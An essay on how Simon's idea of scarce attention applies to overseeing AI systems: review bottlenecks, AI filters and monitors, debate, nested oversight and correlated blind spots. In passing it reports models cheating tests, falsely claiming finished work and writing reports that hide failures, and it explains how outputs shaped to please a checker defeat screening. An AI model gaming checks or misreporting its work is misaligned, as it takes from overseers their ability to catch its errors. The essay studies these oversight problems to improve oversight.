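# How well Herbert Simon's idea of scarce attention applies to AI oversight and alignment

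## What did Simon say about scarce attention, and who applies it to AI oversight?

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist and economist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on how people in organisations make decisions. He also helped found the field of artificial intelligence, and in the 1950s he worked with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw to write one of the first programs to prove mathematical theorems.

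In "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a talk published in 1971, Simon argued that plentiful information makes attention scarce, because people have limited time and focus to give it. He concluded that people who design organisations should aim to conserve attention. People now apply the same reasoning to AI systems, which write code, reports and research papers faster than anyone can check them. Those who have to do the checking often describe the problem in words close to Simon's. Because the talk contains much more than its one famous sentence, judging how well his reasoning carries over requires looking at exactly what he claimed.

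### Rabbits, lettuce and line printers

Simon built the argument on a story about rabbits, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints with other long extracts from the talk. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit at Easter, and the rabbits soon multiplied. Whether a place has too many rabbits depends on how much food it has for them, so lettuce is scarce where rabbits are plentiful. Calling this a lettuce shortage doesn't change the facts, but it makes clear that somebody has to decide which rabbits get the lettuce.

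Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. His widely quoted conclusion is that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and the less quoted half of the same sentence adds that this attention needs to be allocated efficiently. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, credits Simon with moving the discussion away from the supply of information. Oversupply would call for producing less information, but if attention is the scarce resource, production can keep rising as long as somebody arranges who reads what.

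Simon also said that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, in time. He suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. The same calculation is worse for an office memo. If the writer spends an hour on it and two hundred colleagues spend five minutes each reading it, the readers together spend nearly seventeen hours.

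Simon's example of an organisation that got this wrong was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind on incoming dispatches when events abroad were busy. The office saw this as a communications crisis and replaced the teletypes with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the others who had to deal with the messages could cope with so many more. The messages printed faster, but people still had limited attention for reading them. Simon attributed such mistakes to habits people had formed when information was scarce. His generation had grown up on the story of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book, and most of them still could not throw a book away.

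### The remedy

According to Simon, a unit that processes information, whether a new department or a computer, lowers the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", that is, if it takes in more information than it gives out. The information it takes in must also be material that others used to receive. If a new department circulates a two-page digest of foreign newspapers that nobody in the building used to read, it adds two pages to everyone's reading, however good the digest is.

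*Information and Attention* quotes a passage in which Simon describes two ways a unit can pass on less information than it takes in. It can receive and store what others would otherwise have had to receive, as a registry does when it keeps files until someone asks for one. Or it can turn its input into something that takes less time to read, like a desk officer who reads forty dispatches and sends up a page. A person, unit or program that does either is a filter. Simon thought designers usually started by asking what a system would supply, when they should have asked how much it would keep back. He thought a management information system should reduce the time a manager spends receiving information.

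The remedy grew out of work Simon had been doing since the 1940s. *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treats organisations as a way for people with limited reasoning power to do together what none of them could think through alone. Simon later called this limit bounded rationality. People lack the knowledge, time and computing power to find the best option, so they "satisfice", or take one that is good enough. Many ordinary features of organisations save attention. In a hierarchy of decisions, those at the top settle aims that those below can take as given. Division of labour narrows what each person has to look at. Standing procedures deal with routine cases, and under management by exception (a practice older than Simon's work) only the exceptions go up to the manager. Simon and James March also coined the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people pass conclusions up without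 the evidence behind them.

Attention is scarce because people can attend to only a little at once. Simon's 1967 paper *Motivational and Emotional Controls* puts the limit at "only a few chunks", which faster printers don't raise.

### From the manager's desk to AI oversight

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Oversight means checking what an AI system does or produces, with the power to correct, reject or stop it. Alignment depends on oversight both during training, when somebody has to judge which outputs are good, and after release, when somebody has to catch what training missed. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools, Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk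 systems to have human overseers who can monitor them and deal with anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules assume reviewers can keep scrutinising the output, however much there is. Scalable oversight is research into methods that keep human supervision reliable as AI systems produce more and become more capable.

Simon's terms translate fairly directly:

| In Simon's organisation | In AI oversight |
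|---|---|
| Incoming information (dispatches, reports, news) | AI output (code, answers, records of an agent's actions and reasoning) |
| The manager who has to read and decide | The overseer who has to approve, correct or stop |
| The staff unit or computer that condenses | An AI monitor that reads everything and passes on summaries or warnings |
| The registry that stores files until someone asks | Logs that an auditor can open later |
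| Management by exception | Escalation, where an agent asks a person only in certain cases |
| Faster printers, same foreign minister | More agents, same number of reviewers |

The last row is the easiest to find in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who took up language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background, while referees have no more hours in the day than before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey in which software practitioners described their use of agents. Several interviewees said that they skip or give up on the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much of it or it takes too much attention. Of the survey respondents, 25.2% felt that their attention was limited or had declined over time. One interviewee paid less attention to permission requests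 as they became familiar, though another had grown more careful after reading "horror stories". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the same problem in systems of many agents, whose activity compounds with their number. Because the interviews and survey rely on people's accounts of their own habits, they are good evidence that reviewers feel short of attention, but weaker evidence about how many flaws they miss.

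A team at OpenAI ran short of human attention and applied something very like Simon's remedy. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Human testing became the bottleneck, so the team made the application's screens and logs readable to Codex, which could then reproduce bugs and check its own fixes, and moved almost all review to agents. People may still review a change but do not have to, and an agent escalates to a person "only when judgment is required". The arrangement saves attention by Simon's test, because the agents absorb material that an engineer would otherwise have read. It is less clear whether it keeps the software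 sound. The product had hundreds of internal users, but Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well the structure of such a codebase holds up over years.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, treats oversight in general as a problem of allocating attention. He observes that people have mostly used computers by giving commands and looking at the response, which doesn't work when an agent runs for days. The person becomes a supervisor, and a supervisor with hundreds of agents cannot follow any of them in detail, so they must decide which agents to examine closely and which behaviour calls for intervention. Foster wants supervisors to have summaries of an agent's goals, recent actions and pending decisions that they can take in quickly, and accurate information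 about its track record, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little.

In this scheme, escalation needs an explicit policy that weighs the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent continue. That means the agent should stop and ask when the probability of an error times the damage it would do exceeds the value of the person's time, assuming the person would correct the error. Foster also lists human attention, along with money and computation, among the resources an agent uses to pursue its goal. This goes a step beyond Simon's observation in the talk that the burden of information falls on the recipient, because an agent with a limited allowance of human attention would have to account for that burden before it sent anything.

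*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models the filter mathematically. A quick screen scores K items, and people can then properly verify only B of them. If a share p of all the items is worth verifying, a random selection will contain the same share on average. Selecting by score can raise that share to at most about p + 0.59√(JK/B), where J is how many bits of information a score gives about whether an item is worth verifying. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are worth verifying, reviewers have time to check 100, and each score gives 0.001 bits. Random selection would find one such item on average, while screening could find up to about twenty. The gain depends on a few items scoring far above the rest. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, enlarging the pool soon stops helping much.

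### Who has read the 1971 talk

Few of these writers seem to have got the idea from Simon's talk. Foster cites Simon, but for the 1955 paper on bounded rationality. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, also borrows bounded rationality, along with satisficing. The developers skimmed, treated a plan as a proxy for the agent's work, and took passing tests as a sign of correct code. Lopopolo calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource", and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, see people's capacity to verify as the limit on growth, but neither work mentions Simon. You's model draws on rational inattention, a branch of economics that accounts for the effort of processing information. The most direct application that names the 1971 talk is in a much weaker source, You On AI Field Guide's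 *Herbert Simon*, a page on the companion site to a book series that includes AI-written volumes. According to the page, AI has relaxed the limits on information, computation and time, but not on attention.

So many people have reached the diagnosis on their own, by describing problems they ran into at work, that this is some evidence for it. But they don't automatically learn the test that Simon attached to the remedy, and an AI tool that summarises things nobody was reading before can easily fail that test.

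### What the transfer takes for granted

Simon's argument applies to AI only if the reader could judge the material given enough time, the filter serves the reader, and people can allocate attention like a resource.

As an example of judgement, Simon described meeting people who talk too fast to refute and finding the hole in their argument the next day. His father had taught him never to sign anything in front of the salesman. That rule works for a listener who can find the hole when given time. Martin Shubik, an economist on the same panel, instead described a small shareholder who can be swindled with full accounts because he does not understand the footnotes. Simon's argument therefore applies to AI only if overseers can find the flaws in its output when they have time to look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) assumes that they currently can,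 and expects the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before the output goes beyond what experts can understand.

A desk officer who condenses forty dispatches into a page is supposed to be on the minister's side. Simon's test compares how much goes in with how much comes out, so it would not reveal a disloyal officer. In AI oversight, the filter is often another model, or the same model that produced the work. Codex, for example, reviewed its own changes before other agents looked at them. You's main results leave out adversarial producers, who shape their material to score well on the screen.

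Lettuce is easy to allocate because a leaf that one rabbit eats is gone for the others, and it feeds any rabbit about equally well. Allocating oversight the same way assumes that an hour of a supervisor's attention can move from one agent to another and be worth about the same. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who also replied to Simon, divided attention into a series of operations, from recognising what to look at, through tracking and interpreting it, to choosing a response and learning from the result. He thought memory played a large part in them. Foster's supervisor, with hundreds of agents to watch, would have to go through that series again for each one.

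## Is the limit on oversight human attention or human competence?

Suppose the people who oversee an AI system had unlimited time to examine each of its outputs, but could not spend that time studying the subject. They would find some of the flaws they now miss for lack of attention. They would still miss others because they lack the competence to recognize them, and saving attention would not help with those. The test excludes study because a reviewer with unlimited time could otherwise take a degree in the subject and gain the missing competence.

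Simon's fast talkers exploit limited attention, since a day's delay is enough to defeat them. Simon was also optimistic about people in general. Conversable Economist quotes his view that people at all levels of intelligence have common sense to protect them from the worst of their information environment. Shubik's shareholder is limited by competence, since more time with the footnotes won't make them any clearer. In a passage that Caulfield reprints, Shubik concluded that the best system for protecting an average stockholder would not supply full, detailed accounts. Simon might also have shortened the accounts, to save the shareholder's time, but Shubik worried that a swindler can use the detail. If so, it matters a good deal who shortens them.

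AI researchers have used "scalable oversight" for problems of both attention and competence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used it for training a system towards a goal that is impractical to evaluate often. One example was an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge its work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user sees any dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, used the term for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task itself. More time would solve the earlier problem, but it might not be enough for a supervisor who is less capable than the system.

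In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. The other three bottlenecks are biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, and limited counterfactual reasoning. Contested values don't fit the unlimited-time test very well, because two reviewers who disagree about what a good answer would be may still disagree after a month, even if neither lacks time or expertise.

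### When reviewers run out of time

Catalini and colleagues make the strongest claim that attention is the limit. They argue that someone who can judge one agent's work cannot keep up with a hundred agents working at once, because they would have to make the same judgement a hundred times in the same number of hours. They think this also explains why people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, since a person can check the results in seconds.

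Standards can often be written down and applied by a machine. Catalini and colleagues then count the check as a task for machines rather than as human oversight. One example is a unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as it should. People are left to check work whose quality depends on context and on knowledge that nobody has managed to put into rules. A reviewer's experience matters most for these checks, which makes it harder to believe that time is the only limit.

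Still, people could catch many of the current flaws if they had more time to look. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite AI developers' figures on how models handle impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. A programmer who opens the files can usually see that the work isn't there. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about competence, but they agree that many errors are relatively easy to catch at the moment.

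*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of the oversight they described was review of finished code, which was slow for two reasons. They had not written the code, so they had to work out how it fitted together, and one developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. They also had to review everything again whenever they asked the agent for a fix, in case it had changed other parts.

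A patient reviewer would overcome both obstacles. The developers also seem to have given more attention to higher-stakes work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The developers described a different problem when they worked with unfamiliar tools. One whose agent used a software library they had never worked with said they usually had to trust the model. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. This developer had just admitted to not being a good judge of Go code, but said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Nobody knows how many flaws got through despite this full review. A third ran the same prompt through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the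 two agents don't tend to make the same mistakes. The seventeen interviews, mostly from one company and about fairly small tasks, can't establish how common each problem is, but they do show that experienced people meet both in the same job.

### When more time would not help

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the customer's ignorance is the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work. He describes a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth thinks the video is too optimistic because the client has hired a real expert. A client that confused could just as easily have hired a charlatan, since it takes some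 expertise to recognise an expert. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who said that people without taste cannot pick a good designer, even from a portfolio or a list of awards.

In Wentworth's example from AI, nobody is short of time. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and reports that it is only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. The boss takes this to mean that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. The report was short and true, but the boss still drew the wrong conclusion, because a prediction of internet text is little evidence of whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this. He also points out that trial and error doesn't help a client who can't see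 that anything has gone wrong. He advises people to learn more about the subject themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge makes a difference.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't explain how. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether. Human approval on such fuzzy tasks does not indicate that the work is correct, and if developers train AI on that approval, it may learn to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

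Much of alignment research has this character, they argue, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results mean for the system they care about. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. A reviewer could read every page carefully, find each paper sound on its own, and still end up far too confident by treating the papers as independent evidence.

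The usual reply is that checking is easier than producing. A reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that if people could not recognise good ideas they were unable to invent, open debate would never get anywhere, and someone who solved alignment could not convince anybody. This seems right but incomplete. People can follow proofs they could never have found, but physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, so they had more to go on than their own judgement of which argument was better. The reviewer also expected outsourcing to help only if people went slowly, thought hard about each proposal and had strong safeguards against deception.

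The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), draws the line in roughly the same place, but is more hopeful about how much of the research people can evaluate. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, which people have evaluated fairly well by running further experiments. He worries most about conceptual work, such as overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe, which reviewers can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. AI agents have already done well at measurable work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents reduced ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits could score, but warns that this may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

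Carlsmith also replies to the competence argument by saying that people can evaluate the process as well as the output. Someone who knows no string theory can still have good reason to trust a textbook on it, because they know that professors wrote it and how professors work. Similarly, a researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about how a model behaves across many situations and what goes on inside it. This would also save attention, since a sound judgement about the process applies to outputs that nobody reads. Carlsmith admits that such evidence may be harder to get for AI than for people. Interpreting it also takes expertise, as the boss in Wentworth's example found out, although the expertise is in how models behave and not in string theory.

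### How the two limits multiply

In practice a reviewer has to look at a flawed output and also recognise the flaw. Call the share of flawed outputs that somebody examines coverage, and the chance that the examiner recognises the flaw the detection rate. Then:

flaws caught = flaws × coverage × detection rate

If 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, reviewers who read 200 at random will see about two of the flawed ones.

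| | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs read (coverage 2%) | 1.8 flaws caught | 0.1 |
| All 10,000 read (coverage 100%) | 90 | 5 |

Skilled reviewers who read 200 outputs are short of attention. Reading more outputs would help them far more than perfecting their skill, which would raise their catch only from 1.8 to 2. For reviewers who read everything and catch five, only a better detection rate would help, whether it comes from training, more expert reviewers or AI assistance. Which limit matters more therefore depends on whether coverage or the detection rate is lower for the task at hand.

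Catalini and colleagues have an equation of much the same form. They define the capacity for work that is hard to measure, including oversight, as a person's stock of experience multiplied by the hours they spend on that work. Although they call the limit bandwidth, expertise is one of its two factors. They add that an expert achieves far more in an hour than a novice does, and that hiring more people doesn't build up experience quickly.

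Taken literally, however, their product implies that ten novices, each with a tenth of an expert's experience, would equal one expert. Detecting flaws may not work that way. If ten reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is about 40%. But if they all lack the same piece of knowledge, the chance stays near 5% however many reviewers there are. Carlsmith similarly thinks a giant team of ordinary online workers would be badly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the work were broken into small tasks.

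The two factors also affect each other, because reviewers who read more have less time for each item. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this interaction. In one version, the chance of detecting an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort a worker puts into checking and α is the worker's reliability as a checker. More effort always raises that chance, but by less and less.

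Suppose reviewers have 200 hours for the 10,000 outputs, and an hour's examination gives a 90% chance of catching a flaw. Spending an hour on each of 200 outputs catches 1.8 flaws, as before. Spending 72 seconds on every output lowers the detection rate to about 4.5%, but catches 4.5 flaws. Skimming catches more because the first seconds of checking find the most. But it would miss flaws that become visible only after twenty minutes of working out how the code fits together. A detection rate of around 5% can also come from haste as well as from ignorance, and the only way to tell which is to give the reviewers longer and see whether they do better.

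Huang and colleagues then model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker picks whichever option gains them the most for their effort, and a small difference in ability can abruptly change that choice. When the model includes a tight time limit, some workers no longer have time to do the whole task by hand. Those who are poor at checking switch to delegating without checks, because checking would take effort and catch few errors. A shortage of time therefore does the most damage where competence is already low, even though everyone in the model behaves rationally.

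The model also implies that training can leave an employer worse off. A worker who gets slightly better at checking may switch from doing a task by hand to delegating it before their checks are good enough to make up for the AI's errors. The model's parameters are illustrative, so how often this happens in real workplaces is unknown.

To show how real data could supply such parameters, Huang and colleagues used the records of one clinician who had diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. From the results they inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors while spending around 90% of the longest checking time in the records. On their curve, using all of that time would have raised the detection rate only to about 10%. This suggests that competence was the limit, but the estimate depends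 on a single case, because the AI alone was right in 14 cases and the clinician with AI in 15. The clinician was right in 17 cases without AI, and matching that score with AI would have tripled the inferred detection rate.

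## Does Simon's remedy of filtering work when AI does the filtering?

A filter saves attention by withholding information, so the people who rely on it usually can't tell whether it withheld the right things. Simon knew this from his work with James March on uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on conclusions without the evidence. In their 1958 example, somebody turns questionnaires into statistical tables and everyone else reads the tables. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes their view that a reader can check whether a message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but otherwise has to accept it "pretty much as it stands". On their account, how far to trust the message depends mostly on what the reader knows about the source and its biases.

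A minister can learn, for instance, that a desk officer is always too gloomy about France. Hansen and Borch, whose team interviewed 182 people in finance, found this kind of knowledge hard to get about machine learning. The models made markets more predictable, but their users often could not explain how the models, particularly neural networks, reached their predictions. The interviews ended in 2020, and today's language models can produce explanations in words, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

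Uncertainty also gets lost when one AI agent hands work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may be almost evenly split between several search queries, yet the next agent receives a single well-formed query, just as it would if the first agent had been sure. In the paper's tests, models were less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of the earlier doubt. The paper favors taking this signal from the agent's internal state, because a single confidence score can't convey why something is doubtful. But a human overseer at the end of the chain can't read an internal state, and so would still depend on somebody's translation of it.

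In his 1971 reply to Simon, Karl Deutsch argued, according to Caulfield, that organisations should accept some duplication and a less hierarchical flow of information, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something important. Duplication uses up some of the attention that filtering saves, since two desk officers covering the same dispatches send up two pages instead of one. The second officer helps only if the two miss different things.

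### Screening with escalation

The simplest AI filter reads everything and passes on the suspicious items in full. Managers have long used accounts similarly. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* describes a 1954 study of seven organisations in which Simon and his colleagues found that managers used accounting figures to see which problems to look into, as well as how well they were doing.

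In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed and reviewers have time to read 200. If a filter flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones, it will flag 80 flawed outputs and 495 sound ones, or 575 in all. Reviewers who read 200 of those at random will see about 28 flawed outputs, instead of the two they would see without the filter.

| | Flawed outputs among the 200 read | Caught at a 90% detection rate | Caught at a 5% detection rate |
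|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| With the filter | 28 | 25 | 1.4 |

The filter helps skilled reviewers a lot, and they would catch more flaws if they also read the other 375 flagged items. Reviewers who recognise one flaw in twenty still catch only about one flaw. Neither group sees the 20 flawed outputs that the filter did not flag. Finding those by sampling would be slow, because a reviewer would have to read about 470 of the 9,425 unflagged outputs to come across one.

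You's model of screening has the same structure. In it, the most that people can learn is

I × B × (p + 0.59√(JK/B))

where B is the number of items they verify, I is what they learn from one that is worth verifying, and the bracket is the ceiling on the share of such items that screening can achieve. If verification yields nothing, I is zero and screening adds nothing, however large the pool or good the screen. Since the square-root term is only an upper limit, it can't replace the counts in the table, which follow from the filter's own error rates. You also recommends publishing the results of verification so that others can reuse them, which gets more out of the same attention without a better filter.

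The numbers in the table, like You's main results, depend on the assumption that nobody shapes the items to get past the filter. If flawed outputs looked no more suspicious than sound ones, the filter would flag 5% of each. The 500 flagged items would contain five flaws, and reviewers who read 200 of them would find two, the same as with no filter. If flawed outputs looked *less* suspicious than sound ones, reviewers would do better to read at random. Training that rewards pleasing the checker pushes in this direction even if the model isn't scheming.

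### Condensing

Anthropic built a filter closer to Simon's desk officer in October 2024, when it let its model Claude operate computers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that some misuse is visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website could come from a tester or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. One model call therefore condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small units of text or image that a model processes), into a few hundred. Another reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report grades the potential harm and cites specific interactions, so a person can check the report against them.

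Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed these. Reports on whole patterns of use are harder to validate because they contain more inference. When a reviewer agreed that a report suggested misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a good way to expose false alarms, but it is less likely to reveal misuse that a report left out, because reviewers made the check only when a report suggested misuse.

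By Simon's test, it isn't obvious that this system saves anyone's attention. Nobody was reading most of the traffic before, because reviewing all of it was never practical, so the reports add to what people have to read. In return, Anthropic gets much higher coverage of the traffic. The citations also undo some of the uncertainty absorption by letting readers go back to the evidence.

Anthropic's role in deciding what the summaries should report matters here. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises most agent systems for presenting their own work "on their own terms", so the person overseeing an agent sees what its display happens to offer. Agents have also written reports that concealed failures. A minister who asked the desk officer to summarise the officer's own mistakes would have the same problem.

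### Assisted judgement

The filters described so far choose or shorten what people read. Other methods try to improve the reader's judgement by having AI criticise an answer, argue about it or break the question into easier parts. This assisted judgement goes beyond Simon's remedy because it may give people more to read.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had human judges answer questions about a story they could not see. Two AI debaters with access to the story argued for different answers, supporting them with quotations that a program checked against the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. But most of them could presumably have answered without help if they had been given the text and enough time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that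 debate can replace a long read, but weaker evidence that it can help judges who lack the competence to answer on their own.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The experiment collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, and took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict. Without AI help, the human verdict was right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they sometimes erred on different items. Always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78%.

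The researchers then gave raters one of two kinds of help. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini, most of them already filled in. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the items that the model got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is there for, human accuracy fell:

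| Help given | Right on the model's errors, unassisted | Right on the model's errors, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Assisted raters did better on items the model got right, so the average hides their loss on the other items. Listing the correct answer among the candidates did not help much either. On one of the deception datasets, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one, although they could not see which candidate was Sonnet's top one.

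These comparisons between conditions don't cleanly test cause, and the raters were paid online workers, so experts might do better. Still, the result suggests assistance can lower the detection rate while accuracy appears unchanged. Shi, Christ and colleagues also tried to decide automatically when to believe the human and when to believe the model. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and pairing, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two.

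They think it is more promising to show people evidence without the model's verdict. In an earlier fact-checking study that one of them, Rishub Jain, ran with other colleagues, this led people to rely on the model more appropriately. Showing the evidence without the verdict is the reverse of uncertainty absorption, and it uses some of the attention that a filter is meant to save, because readers have to work out the conclusion themselves.

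Even if assistance works for today's models, people may have to supervise much more capable ones. One proposal, nested oversight, is for a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how well this would work. They had models of different ability play overseer and opponent in four games, and fitted curves relating success to general capability, measured in Elo points as in chess. They then calculated the chance of success when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer. A chess player with that lead would be expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scored. The estimated chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame, and it fell further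 as the gap grew.

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only about half the time. The games had no human judges and the nested results are calculations, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The steep decline and the large difference between tasks are harder to dismiss.

### A proof checker and a test of taste

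The best filter for AI output so far is probably the proof checker that mathematicians use. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read it. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. People still had to confirm that the formal statement at the top really was the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short and many mathematicians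 are competent to judge it.

This is uncertainty absorption on an enormous scale, but it is harmless because nobody has to trust the author. The checker applies fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step no matter how persuasive the step is or how capable its author is.

Proposals for safety research have no such checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), where two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A model that screened research proposals at this level would save its readers time, but its selection would be close to random.

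### Why more layers may not help

If one AI filter misses too much, the obvious response is to add another, as Deutsch proposed. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the one that missed 20 of the 100 flaws. If its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, only four flaws will get past both. Reviewers can also start with the 89 or so items that both filters flagged, 64 of which are flawed, and then read those that only one flagged. In their 200 readings, they would see about 68 flawed outputs instead of 28.

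If the second filter is effectively a copy of the first, it flags the same items and misses the same 20 flaws, so reviewers become more confident without catching more flaws. Catalini and colleagues warn of this when AI verifies AI, because the models share blind spots. Their argument is theoretical, but Shi, Christ and colleagues measured the overlap. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

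| How the two filters' misses are related | Flaws that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4 |
| Correlation 0.41 (as between people and a model) | about 11 |
| Correlation 0.60 (as between Sonnet and Gemini) | about 14 |
| Identical | 20 |

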